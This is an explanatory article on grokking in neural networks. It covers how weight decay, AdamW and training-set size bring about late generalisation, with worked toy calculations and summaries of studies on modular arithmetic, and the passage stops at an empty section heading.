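# Weight decay, training-set size and grokking

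## What grokking is and how weight decay works

In grokking, a neural network fits its training data early but starts to predict unseen data correctly only much later. The best-known examples are small networks that learn arithmetic tables. In these networks, grokking appears most clearly when they train repeatedly on the same small training set with strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each training step.

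Training a network changes its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. Experimenters divide their examples into a training set, which they use to train the network, and a test set, which they hold back. Training loss and test loss are the average losses over each set. Accuracy is the share of examples that the network answers correctly. A network overfits when it does well on the training set and badly on the test set. An epoch is one pass through the training set. In full-batch training, every step uses the whole training set, so each epoch is one step.

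In grokking, the training loss can keep falling after training accuracy reaches 100%. The networks in these experiments assign a probability to every possible answer, and the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right one (the cross-entropy loss). Accuracy only requires the right answer to have the highest probability, so it can reach 100%, but the loss can only approach zero. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the common summary of grokking, "it generalised after reaching zero loss", is wrong for this reason. A network that gets every training answer right can still lower its loss by scaling up its outputs. Larger outputs generally require larger weights, so the training loss keeps pushing the weights up while weight decay pulls them down, long after training accuracy has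 stopped changing.

Two kinds of weight setting give good training accuracy. A memorising solution reproduces the training answers but does not predict unseen ones, while a generalising solution implements a rule that holds for both seen and unseen inputs. In grokking, training loss falls early, but test loss stays high until it falls abruptly much later. The network already gets the training answers right by then, so it is not obvious what drives the late change.

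### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*, using a verb from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. They trained a small transformer (the network architecture behind current language models) to fill in missing entries in tables of binary operations, where each entry is the c in an equation a ∘ b = c. They compare the task to a Sudoku. They tried a dozen operations, most of them arithmetic modulo 97 and the rest built on permutations of five objects. Each element was represented by an arbitrary symbol instead of digits, so the network could learn what "17" means only from the equations containing its symbol.

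Their best-known run trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. Test loss rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000, and only then began to fall. This pattern was typical when the training set was close to the smallest that still led to generalisation within their step limit.

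Most explanations of grokking rely on weight decay, but the division run that made grokking famous didn't use it. Power and colleagues used strong weight decay for most experiments and found it particularly effective at improving generalisation. They note in their appendix that they switched it off for the division run to show how late generalisation can begin.

### The standard run

Nanda and colleagues used a smaller, simpler set-up, which is the best one to keep in mind. Their network learns addition modulo 113. Given two numbers a and b between 0 and 112, it must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The training fraction, the share of all possible inputs used for training, is 30%, or about 3,830 pairs. The other 8,940 or so form the test set, so the network is tested on every pair it did not see in training.

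| Setting | Value in the standard run |
|---|---|
| Network | one-layer transformer, 4 attention heads, embedding size 128, 512 hidden units |
| Input and output | "a b =", with the answer read off at the "=" position |
| Training data | 30% of 12,769 pairs, full batch |
| Optimiser | AdamW |
| Learning rate η | 0.001 |
| Weight decay λ | 1 |
| Length | 40,000 epochs |

These dimensions add up to roughly 225,000 weights, or almost sixty per training example. This gives the network ample capacity to memorise the training examples, which it does first. Nanda and colleagues trained it from five random initialisations, and each time it finished memorising by about epoch 1,400. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then climbed to nearly 100%. The main network finished with a test loss of about 0.00000024, compared with about 4.7 for a network that spreads its probability evenly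 over the 113 answers.

The network ends up with a rule that treats numbers as rotations. Each number corresponds to an angle on a circle, and adding two numbers means making one turn after the other. A total of 113 brings the angle back to the start. The network does this on several circles at once, and the right answer is the one that matches the resulting angle on every circle.

### Late is not enough

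Nanda and colleagues use the term "grokking" only when training loss and test loss initially diverge. They do not apply it when the two losses improve together, however late or sudden the improvement. They add that Power and colleagues used the word differently.

Power and colleagues define "grokking" in the strict sense, in which generalisation comes long after overfitting, but they sometimes use the word more loosely. In their list of contributions, where they define the term, they apply it to test accuracy that starts to rise "long after severely overfitting". They also distinguish it from an earlier "grok-like" learning curve by Neelakantan and colleagues, which they say came from difficulty in optimisation, whereas their own phenomenon concerns generalisation. Their abstract, however, describes grokking as going from chance to perfect generalisation and adds that this *can* happen well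 past the point of overfitting, which makes the delay sound optional. In an appendix on the shape of the loss surface, they also use "grok" for networks that simply reached high test accuracy within a fixed number of steps.

The strict usage is worth keeping because the two patterns need different explanations. When both losses plateau and then drop together, the network had not found any good solution before the drop, so we need to explain why the search took so long. In grokking, the network already had a solution that worked on its training data, and the question is why training made it switch to a different one.

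Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add five-digit numbers, drawing new pairs at every step. With ten billion possible pairs, the examples almost never repeated, and the training and test losses fell together. When they restricted training to 700 fixed examples of the same task, the losses diverged and the network grokked.

Both versions of the experiment contain a phase change, a stretch of training in which a loss falls abruptly after a plateau. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the same project, states that some tasks show a phase change however much data the network gets, and that limited data together with strong regularisation turns that phase change into grokking. Regularisation here means any pressure during training towards simpler solutions. Examples include weight decay; dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during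 training; and an ℓ1 penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

### Two ways of shrinking the weights

The usual measure of a network's size is its weight norm, written ‖w‖: the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The oldest way to keep it down is an L2 penalty, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. Let g be the gradient of the original loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The penalty contributes λw to the gradient, so a step of plain gradient descent becomes

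w ← w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

The update on the right-hand side multiplies every weight by slightly less than one, then takes the ordinary gradient step. An L2 penalty and weight decay are therefore the same procedure for plain gradient descent, and many people use the two names interchangeably.

The equivalence does not hold for Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, m̂, and a running average of their squares, v̂. It then steps along the "normalised gradient", m̂/(√v̂ + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As a result, a weight with consistently small gradients moves about as fast as one with consistently large gradients.

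If the penalty sits inside the loss, its gradient goes through the same normalisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the resulting update, in slightly simplified form, as

w ← w − η(m̂ + λw)/(√v̂ + ε)

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed taking the decay out of the fraction. In the form that most software now uses, their AdamW rule is

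w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

or, in words, w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η × (normalised gradient). They also proved that the difference is real: when an optimiser rescales different weights by different amounts, no choice of L2 coefficient reproduces decoupled decay. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) draws the line even tighter and counts gradient descent with momentum among the methods for which the equivalence fails.

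For example, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a penalty inside Adam shrinks a weight with √v̂ = 10 by 0.01% per step and a weight with √v̂ = 0.1 by 1%. AdamW shrinks both by 0.1% per step. A penalty inside Adam therefore shrinks the weights with the largest gradients least.

The simplified formula leaves out that the penalty's own gradient also feeds into v̂. Once the network has fitted its training data and the gradient of the original loss has become very small, nearly all of both averages comes from the penalty. Then m̂ ≈ λw and √v̂ ≈ λ|w|, so λ cancels, and the weight moves towards zero by about η per step whether λ is 0.01 or 1. The strength of a penalty inside Adam can therefore stop mattering during grokking's long plateau, while under AdamW the pull towards zero remains proportional to λ. Two experiments that both report "λ = 1" may pull their weights towards zero with quite different strength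 if one uses a penalty inside Adam and the other uses AdamW.

### Why λ = 1 is strong

Even within AdamW, λ has two meanings. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original rule, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − λ (apart from any schedule), regardless of the learning rate, so λ = 1 would erase the old weights at every step. PyTorch, the library Nanda and colleagues used to train their networks, first multiplies λ by the learning rate, as Schaipp (2024) explains in *How to jointly tune learning rate and weight decay for AdamW*. In the standard run, weight decay therefore shrinks the weights by 0.001 × 1, or 0.1%, per step.

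The effect is small at each step, but it compounds. PyTorch's *AdamW* defaults to λ = 0.01 with the same learning rate of 0.001, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 0.1 as a typical value for training large language models. The table shows how much each value would shrink a weight that received no gradient, with the learning rate held at 0.001.

| λ | Shrinkage per step | Steps to halve a weight | Share left after 10,000 steps |
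|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001% | about 69,000 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | about 6,900 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.1% | about 690 | 0.005% |

When the standard run starts to generalise, a weight that no longer did anything useful would still have 90% of its size with the default value, but would be gone with λ = 1. Anything that remains in the standard network at epoch 10,000 is there because gradients from the training loss keep rebuilding it.

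Decay also limits how large a weight can get. A weight stops changing only when the two terms of the AdamW rule cancel, which requires its size to equal the size of the normalised gradient divided by λ. Adam's normalised gradient rarely goes much above 1, so a settled weight is at most roughly 1 when λ = 1, compared with roughly 100 under the default λ.

These effects depend on the product ηλ as well as on λ alone, so comparing papers only by λ can be misleading. In a small regression experiment, Schaipp found that the best λ in PyTorch's version shifts with the learning rate η, and he recommends halving one when doubling the other. If a paper reports λ without η, readers can't calculate the per-step decay.

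To explain grokking this way, we need to answer three questions. Which solution does weight decay favour, given that both fit the training data and it shrinks every weight by the same fraction? How much training data is needed before the generalising solution can fit it with smaller weights than the other solution? And what determines the delay in the standard run, where the model gets the training answers right thousands of epochs before the test answers?

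## How weight decay favours the generalising solution

Weight decay applies the same rule to every weight, but it can favour one solution over another because some solutions fit the training data equally well with smaller weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) based a theory of grokking on this idea in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*.

They treat the network as a mixture of circuits, parts that each carry out one identifiable computation. A circuit takes an input and produces a score, or logit, for every possible answer. The network adds up the logits and converts them into probabilities, so the further the right answer's logit lies above the others, the more confident the network is. Circuit efficiency is how much confidence in the right answer a circuit yields for a given weight norm. The theory has three premises:

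1. Two families of circuits fit the training data, one that memorises and one that generalises.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. Training builds the generalising circuit more slowly.

If all three conditions hold, the memorising circuit forms first, and training loss falls while test loss stays high. Once the generalising circuit starts to form, the network can lower its total loss (training loss plus the penalty for large weights) by growing that circuit and shrinking the memorising one. Test loss drops when the generalising circuit's logits start to dominate on unseen inputs.

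Without the first premise, the network would have nothing to switch to. Without the second, nothing would make it switch, and without the third, it would generalise from the start, so test loss would never lag behind. Varma and colleagues checked this with a simulation in which the "circuits" were two fixed lookup tables. Both tables gave the right answer on training inputs, but on test inputs the generalising table was right and the memorising table was confidently wrong. Training could only change how strongly each table counted. At full strength, the generalising table had a norm of 1 and the memorising table had a norm of 2. The generalising table grew more slowly because it started from a much smaller value.

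With these settings the generalising table stayed negligible until about step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising one, while the total norm fell. When the experimenters raised the generalising table's norm to 4, it never grew and test loss stayed high. When they gave both tables the same starting values, test loss fell along with training loss and there was no grokking. The three premises are therefore enough to produce the curves, but the experimenters wrote them into the tables by hand, so the simulation can't show that real networks satisfy them.

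Nanda and colleagues had already supplied evidence for the first and third premises in real networks. Their rotation algorithm is a generalising circuit, and they could detect it growing between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400 of the standard run, while test loss was still flat. The sum of squared weights fell over the same period, then fell more sharply as test loss dropped. Varma and colleagues set out to establish the second premise, and leave open why generalising circuits develop slowly.

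### Comparing solutions at equal training loss

Neither the memorising nor the generalising solution has a fixed weight norm, because a network that gets every training answer right can still lower its loss by growing its weights. A memorising circuit with modest logits can therefore have a smaller norm than a generalising circuit with very large ones, even if the memorising circuit is much less efficient. So weight size alone does not explain why weight decay favours the generalising solution.

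So a comparison of the weights of the generalising and memorising solutions has to hold the training loss constant. Nanda and colleagues write in an appendix that the generalising solution has smaller weights "holding train loss fixed". They also expect it to settle at a slightly lower training loss than memorisation would, since extra confidence adds less to its weight penalty.

### A toy calculation

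The numbers in this illustration are invented, but they show how the trade-off works. Take a single circuit with squared weight norm N. It places the right answer's logit above each of the P − 1 wrong answers by a margin m = cN, where the constant c stands for the circuit's efficiency. The cross-entropy loss is then

L(m) = ln(1 + (P − 1)e^(−m))

and with an L2 penalty the quantity to minimise is

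L(cN) + (λ/2)N

Let q be the probability that the circuit still gives to all the wrong answers together. The slope of L with respect to the margin is −q, so one more unit of squared norm saves cq in training loss and costs λ/2 in penalty. The circuit stops growing when the two are equal:

q = λ/(2c)

N = (1/c) ln((P − 1)(1 − q)/q)

The following results are for a generalising circuit four times as efficient as a memorising one, with P = 113 and λ = 0.0001.

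| | Generalising | Memorising |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency c | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Remaining error probability q | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Margin m | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Squared norm N | about 535 | about 1,863 |
| Training loss | 0.0025 | 0.010 |
| Penalty | 0.027 | 0.093 |
| Total cost | 0.029 | 0.103 |

The generalising circuit ends up with less than a third of the memorising circuit's squared norm and a lower training loss. To match the memorising circuit's training loss, it would need a squared norm of only 466, exactly a quarter of the memorising circuit's. It grows past that point because further growth still reduces the training loss by more than it increases the weight decay penalty.

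The same arithmetic shows what could cause a late switch to the generalising circuit. Suppose that the network has settled on memorisation, with q = 0.01, and that the two circuits use separate weights and their margins add. Adding one unit of squared norm to either circuit raises the weight-decay penalty by 0.00005. In the memorising circuit, that unit lowers the training loss by 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, which only offsets the penalty. In the generalising circuit, it lowers the loss by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, four times the penalty. The generalising circuit therefore grows, and as it does, q falls. By the time q reaches 0.0025, a unit of squared norm in the memorising circuit lowers the loss by only a quarter of the penalty it adds, and the memorising circuit decays. Training accuracy can be 100% throughout.

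In this toy model the memorising circuit disappears completely, but that result depends on how fast logits grow with the weights. Varma and colleagues consider a circuit in which scaling every weight by a factor s multiplies the logits by s^κ, as happens in a simple network with κ layers. If κ is at least 2, weight decay favours giving all the strength to the most efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, it favours a mixture in which each circuit's strength is proportional to its norm at full strength, raised to the power −2κ/(2 − κ). The toy calculation has κ = 2, since the margin is proportional to the squared norm. The lookup-table simulation used κ = 1.2, so by this formula its memorising table should keep an eighth of the generalising table's strength. The theory does not establish which case applies to a real transformer.

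A circuit can also be too expensive to exist at all. At N = 0 every answer is equally likely, so q = (P − 1)/P, which is the most that q can be here. The first unit of squared norm saves c(P − 1)/P, and each later unit saves less. If λ/2 is larger than that first saving, the circuit never repays its cost, so it vanishes when

λ > 2c(P − 1)/P

The threshold is about 0.0099 for the memorising circuit in the table and about 0.040 for the generalising one. Between those two values, only the generalising circuit can survive.

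There are two reasons not to read these numbers as predictions for the standard run. First, the calculation treats circuits as isolated, but circuits in a real network share weights and can interfere with each other. Second, the calculation includes the penalty in the loss, whereas the standard run uses AdamW, which applies weight decay separately. At λ = 1, the toy formula would eliminate both circuits, yet the standard network generalised almost perfectly.

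The difference comes from Adam's normalisation. In the toy model, the gradient of the training loss weakens as the network becomes more confident, until the penalty balances it. AdamW normalises that gradient but not the decay, so a very small gradient can still keep a weight large. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) examines the case where decay is added to the gradient before Adam normalises it. Multiplying both the gradient and the decay by the same factor did not change the final circuit, and changes to either affected it through their ratio. The loss floor q = λ/(2c) therefore applies to penalties inside the loss, but not to AdamW.

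Varma and colleagues' theory also treats weight decay as a penalty inside the loss, but they trained their networks with AdamW, which applies it separately. For the networks people study, the evidence that the generalising solution is more efficient therefore has to come from measurement.

### Measuring efficiency

To measure a circuit's efficiency, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only that circuit. They used the standard run's task and network, with nearly the same settings.

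To isolate memorisation, they replaced the training answers with random ones. Random answers follow no rule, so a network that fits them must have memorised them, and they attributed its whole weight norm to memorising. To isolate generalisation, they trained on large datasets and checked that the network was using the rotation algorithm. That algorithm can only produce logits built from cosine patterns. There are 56 possible frequencies, and for each one the logit of answer c on the input (a, b) follows the cosine of an angle proportional to a + b − c. They counted a network as purely generalising if these patterns accounted for more than 95% of the size of its logits.

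They then varied the strength of weight decay, the random seed and the number of training examples, and recorded the weight norm and the logit of the correct answer at the end of each run. As the number of examples increased, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach a given logit, while the norm the generalising networks needed stayed the same. The theory requires this pattern, which implies a critical dataset size at which the two kinds of network are equally efficient.

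The measurements were noisy. Generalising networks trained from different seeds differed so much in efficiency that a larger norm did not seem to produce larger logits when all the runs were plotted together. The relationship appeared only among runs with the same seed and dataset size. Varma and colleagues suspect that each seed leads the network to a different set of rotation frequencies, some of which are more efficient than others. The memorising networks covered a much wider range of norms, and at the extremes some were more efficient than the generalising ones. The second premise therefore applies to a particular range of dataset sizes, and even there the outcome can depend on the seed.

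Random answers may also make memorisation look less efficient than it is in a grokking run. Addition gives the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a), and Varma and colleagues note that some networks memorise in a way that respects this symmetry, which could let them store one answer for both orders. This doesn't work when each ordered pair gets its own random label. The experiment is better evidence for the trend with dataset size than for any exact ratio between the two efficiencies.

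In an ordinary run both circuits are present and are harder to separate. Varma and colleagues split the logits into the wave-like part and a remainder, which they treated as memorisation. In one randomly chosen run, the network reached perfect training accuracy by step 200, when its norm peaked. By step 1,500 the norm had fallen, and the wave-like part was contributing more than the remainder to the correct training answers. Test loss began to fall only around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. This order fits the theory, but the method has a known bias. Both circuits raise the logits for the correct answers on the training set, so the wave-like part includes some of the memorising circuit's contribution, which makes generalisation look stronger than it is.

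Later experiments agree that the norm usually falls before generalisation when weight decay is on. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked the norm in 20 runs. In all 14 runs with a real gap between memorising and generalising, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports a norm at the moment of grokking of about 49, 55 and 63 for λ = 3, 1 and 0.3. Stronger decay goes with a smaller norm, as expected if the weights settle where decay balances the training loss. A tenfold change in λ changes the norm by less than a third, so the training loss evidently limits how far decay can shrink most of the weights the network is using.

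However, these measurements are of total norm, and a fall in the total is weaker evidence than a comparison of two circuits at equal loss, because some of the fall may come from weights that never did anything useful. Varma and colleagues suggest this happened in the run they examined closely, where the logits of both circuits rose between steps 200 and 1,500 while the norm fell.

### Does a small norm mean a general rule?

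The definition of the weight norm doesn't refer to rules or unseen inputs, so a solution with a small norm could still be wrong. Suppose two unknown numbers have true values (1, 0), and the only training example shows that twice the first plus the second equals 2. Of all the pairs that fit, (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest sum of squares, 0.8, compared with 1 for the true pair. An L2 penalty therefore leads to the wrong answer. An L1 penalty leads to the right one, because the sum of absolute values is 1.2 for (0.8, 0.4) and 1 for the true pair.

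Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, studied a larger version of this problem. They generated a list of 100 numbers, only 5 of them non-zero, and trained a linear model to recover it from 30 measurements. With a small ℓ1 penalty, the model first fitted the measurements and much later recovered the true list, which is a form of grokking. With an L2 penalty alone, it could not recover the list. They prove that when there are fewer measurements than unknowns, the L2 solution misses any part of the true list that lies outside the directions the measurements cover. If the weights started out large, the error on the true list dropped abruptly as the L2 norm shrank, but the model still settled on a bad solution. They call this "grokking without understanding".

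They also trained a small network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97, using Adam and 40% of the pairs (about 3,760 examples). They compared three penalties: L2, ℓ1 and the nuclear norm, which pushes each weight matrix towards a combination of only a few independent patterns. The network grokked under all three. Under the ℓ1 penalty, it generalised even though its ℓ2 norm (the ordinary weight norm) did not fall steadily after memorisation and even rose.

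Notsawo and colleagues conclude that regularisation causes grokking when it favours a property that the generalising solution has, such as sparse weights. A small ℓ2 norm is one of several such properties, and they argue that it does not reliably indicate generalisation when training penalises something else.

This is a good objection to using the weight norm as a general measure of progress, but a weaker objection to the idea of efficiency. Varma and colleagues prove their result about efficient circuits for a family of norms that includes ℓ1, so under an ℓ1 penalty the relevant measure is the ℓ1 norm, and the ℓ2 norm can rise. In the modular addition runs, the rise also doesn't show that the generalising solution needs a larger ℓ2 norm than memorisation *at the same training loss*, since the network may have become more confident. The recovery problem is stronger evidence against equating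 small weights with general rules. Its squared-error loss doesn't reward ever-growing outputs, and the true solution has a larger ℓ2 norm than a false one that fits the data equally well. Whether L2 regularisation helps therefore depends on the task and the network, and has to be checked each time.

Nanda and colleagues also trained their transformer with ℓ1 penalties, using coefficients of 1, 10 and 100 with three seeds each, and it never grokked. They speculate that this is because the rotation algorithm uses many neurons, whereas an ℓ1 penalty pushes the network to use few. The coefficients may also have been too large, since a network that starts by guessing can reduce its cross-entropy loss by only about 4.7.

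*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that makes a preference for small norms look less arbitrary. It proves that, for looped networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, and for weights of fixed precision, the smallest norm that can produce a given output matches the length of the shortest program that produces it, up to a logarithmic factor. This is because a network with few non-zero weights has a short description, and a short program can be turned into a network with few non-zero weights. But the result concerns the smallest possible norm, and training may end with a norm well above it. The linear model in the recovery problem also cannot express "these five entries and zeros elsewhere" more compactly than as a list of numbers, so the theorem does not support a preference for small norms there.

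*When Data Falls Short* (2025) disputes the efficiency account more directly. In its modular arithmetic experiments, networks without weight decay generalised while their norms rose continuously, so the norm need not fall for a network to grok. The rise from the starting norm does not test the second premise, which compares a memorising and a generalising circuit at equal training loss, because the starting network was neither kind of circuit. Varma and colleagues accept that grokking without weight decay makes their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent itself may exert a similar pressure.

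Even where the norm does fall, the fall might be a result of generalising rather than a cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises this possibility and proposes that the effective learning rate, the size of each step relative to the size of the weights, matters more than the norm. Shrinking the weights or increasing the learning rate η raises the effective learning rate. In the paper's experiments, networks periodically rescaled to their original norm generalised quickly on every seed, whereas networks whose norm varied freely did so only under strong weight decay.

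That is strong evidence that the *fall* in norm does not cause grokking. Efficiency could still matter in such a network, because when the weight norm is fixed, the circuit that produces more confidence per unit of norm gives the lower training loss. The training loss alone would then favour the generalising circuit, and weight decay would be only one of several ways to limit the norm.

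## How much training data grokking needs

In measurements by Varma and colleagues, memorising needed larger weights as the training set grew, while the rule needed weights of the same size throughout. Memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the rule when there are very few examples, and larger weights when there are very many. The two need equally large weights at the critical dataset size.

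Varma and colleagues explain this pattern by considering what happens when a network that has finished training with weight decay is given one more example. If the network already predicts the answer, its loss barely changes and the same weights remain a good solution. If it gets the answer wrong, its weights have to grow to correct the mistake. A memorising circuit gets nearly all new examples wrong, so its efficiency falls with each one, while a generalising circuit's efficiency stays constant. Nanda and colleagues make much the same argument in an appendix that they label as speculation.

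The toy calculation above used an efficiency of c = 0.005 for memorising and c = 0.02 for the rule. Now suppose that memorising one example takes 0.05 units of squared norm per unit of margin. Memorising D examples with margin m then takes N = 0.05Dm, so m = (20/D)N and c = 20/D. The earlier value of 0.005 corresponds to 4,000 examples. The rule takes 50 units of squared norm per unit of margin however large D is. The two are equally efficient when 0.05D = 50, so the crossover is at D = 1,000. With P = 113 and λ = 0.0001 as before, the results are as follows.

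| Examples D | Memorising efficiency c | Memorising squared norm | Total cost of memorising | Total cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.04 | 285 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 535 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.055 | 0.029 |
| 4,000 | 0.005 | 1,863 | 0.103 | 0.029 |

The crossover determines which solution weight decay favours once training has settled, but not how long a network takes to reach it. Most experiments stop after a fixed number of steps, so a run that fails to generalise may have too little data for weight decay to favour the rule, or enough data but too little training time.

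### Sweeps over modular addition

Nanda and colleagues repeated the standard run with different training fractions and then with different moduli. The table gives their results. For a training fraction f and modulus P, the training set has fP² examples, and each number appears in it about 2fP times on average.

| Modulus P | Training fraction | Examples (approx.) | Appearances per number | λ | Result |
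|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | 840 | 32 | 1 | no generalisation |
| 53 | 30% | 840 | 32 | 5 | grokking |
| 113 | 10% | 1,280 | 23 | 1 | no grokking within 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 20% | 2,550 | 45 | 1 | no grokking within 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 30–50% | 3,830–6,380 | 68–113 | 1 | grokking, sooner with more data |
| 113 | 60% or more | 7,660 or more | 136 or more | 1 | immediate generalisation |
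| 401 | 5% | 8,040 | 40 | 1 | no generalisation |
| 401 | 10% | 16,080 | 80 | 1 | no generalisation |
| 401 | 20% | 32,160 | 160 | 1 | immediate generalisation |
| 401 | 30% | 48,240 | 241 | 0.3 to 8 | immediate generalisation |

"Immediate" here means that training and test loss fall together, even if that happens some way into training. At modulus 113, the network fitted its training data equally fast at every fraction, so the extra data shortened only the wait for generalisation. The network behaved the same way at modulus 109.

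Grokking therefore occurs in a middle range of training-set sizes. With too little data, the network memorises the training set and doesn't generalise within the training times tried, while with plenty of data it generalises without a delay. At modulus 401, the range is narrow enough that none of the tested fractions fell within it, and six values of λ at 30% didn't produce grokking either.

The band of training fractions that produces grokking depends on the modulus. At λ = 1, a fraction of 30% leads to no generalisation at modulus 53, grokking at 113 and immediate generalisation at 401. The number of examples needed also depends on the modulus, since about 3,830 are enough at modulus 113 but 16,080 are too few at 401.

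How often each number appears in the training set predicts the outcome better. At λ = 1 the network failed when each number appeared 45 times or fewer, and generalised without delay when each appeared 136 times or more. This would make sense if the weight-decay penalty on the rule grows with the modulus P, because the network has to learn a separate embedding for every number. If that penalty were proportional to P, the critical dataset size would grow in proportion to P and the critical fraction would shrink as 1/P. But the pattern comes from only ten settings and has an exception. The network failed with 80 appearances per number at modulus 401 but grokked with 68 at modulus 113.

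Even for a single task, the band of training-set sizes that produces grokking depends on the details of the network. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, with the same learning rate and λ = 1 as Nanda and colleagues. Their network grokked on 2,000 examples, or 16% of the pairs, and reached 100% test accuracy after about 3,500 steps. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, its test accuracy stayed below 50%. Nanda and colleagues' network trained on 2,550 examples and had not grokked after 40,000 epochs. The two teams built their transformers differently, and neither team isolated which difference matters.

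### Huge tables and tiny training sets

In modular addition the training set is a large part of a small table, so one might suspect that the network merely fills the gaps between examples it has seen. The five-digit addition run counts against this, because its 700 examples were a negligible part of all possible inputs. Nanda and colleagues also found that networks grokked on two other tasks when they trained on 512 fixed examples, and not when every step brought fresh ones:

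- Repeated subsequences. The network reads a random sequence in which one stretch occurs twice, and has to predict the repeated part.
- Skip trigrams. The network reads a sequence containing exactly one number from 10 to 19 among smaller ones, and has to output that number at the end.

For all three tasks, the experimenters looked for the crossover point by hand, using a binary search, and expected grokking slightly above it.

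A training set of 700 random examples covers column addition well, because the task needs only the sums of two digits and a carry. There are 100 possible pairs of digits, so each pair appears about seven times in each column. Likewise, 512 skip-trigram examples show each of the ten possible answers about 51 times. Both training sets include many examples of the parts from which the network can build a rule, and this coverage hardly depends on the number of possible inputs.

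The structure of the operation also changes how much data a network needs. Power and colleagues trained networks on different fractions of the data for each operation and measured the best test accuracy within 100,000 steps. Operations that give the same result in either order, such as x + y, tended to need less data than similar operations that don't, such as x − y. They suspect this is partly because a transformer can easily ignore the order of its inputs.

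Subtraction and division modulo 97 needed about the same amount of data. Every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of one fixed number, so dividing two of them amounts to subtracting their exponents. The network receives numbers only as arbitrary symbols, so the two tasks are nearly the same for it.

For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, no training fraction up to 95% was enough for the network to generalise. The crossover argument allows for this, because even the most efficient rule the network can express may be less efficient than memorising the whole table. The critical dataset size would then be larger than the table. Alternatively, an efficient rule may exist, but training doesn't find it within 100,000 steps.

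### Why a little less data can cost so much time

Power and colleagues measured how much longer a model takes to generalise when it has less training data. They used a table of 14,400 entries that lists the results of combining any two rearrangements of five objects. They gave each run up to 500,000 steps and took the median over seven seeds. When the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data raised the time to reach 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. If that means one percentage point, going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by between 5 and 8. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall slightly as the training set shrank.

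In most machine-learning problems, less data means worse final accuracy. In the grokking experiments, final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of training-set sizes, but smaller sets required more training. Power and colleagues describe the increase in training time as exponential. Varma and colleagues interpret the same curve as faster than exponential, and list the reason among the questions their theory doesn't answer.

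*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason, using a much simpler network that learns ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. The network gives each number a position, which can be a point on a line, adds the positions of its two inputs, and passes the total to a decoder that outputs the answer. If two training examples have the same answer, such as 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, a network that fits both examples and keeps different answers apart has to give both pairs of inputs the same total. Each such match gives an equation that the positions have to satisfy.

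A smaller case shows how the equations can determine the rule. Suppose we train such a network on 0 + 2, 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2, and hold back 1 + 1. We can place 0 at position 0 and 1 at position 1, since this only fixes the origin and the scale. The pairs 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 must have the same total, as must 1 + 3 and 2 + 2, so 2 has to be at position 2 and 3 at position 3. The held-back pair 1 + 1 then has the same total as 0 + 2, so the decoder gives the right answer.

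If 2 + 2 is removed from the training set, the remaining examples no longer determine the rule. The positions 0, 1, 5 and 6 fit all of them: 0 + 2 gives a total of 5, both sums equal to 3 give 6, and 1 + 3 gives 7. But 1 + 1 still gives 2, a total that the decoder was never trained on.

The numbers 0 to 9 form 55 different pairs, and the equations from the training pairs must fix the numbers' positions, apart from the choice of origin and scale. Liu and colleagues calculate that a random training set is likely to do this once it contains about 40% of the pairs, or 22 of them. When they trained real networks of this kind, the time to reach evenly spaced positions also changed sharply around 40%. Two training sets of equal size can have different outcomes because they contain different pairs.

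Their theory also explains the slowdown. In it, training shrinks each pattern of error in the equations at its own rate, and the slowest rate sets the time to generalise. Below the threshold, that rate is usually zero because the data don't fully determine the positions. Just above it, the rate is positive but small, and it grows on average as more examples are added. The predicted times follow the trend in the trained networks but don't match them closely.

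Liu and colleagues' critical size is the smallest amount of data that determines the right representation. Unlike Varma and colleagues' critical size, it does not depend on the weight norm. Either threshold could produce results like those of the sweep at modulus 113.

### Taking data away from a network that has generalised

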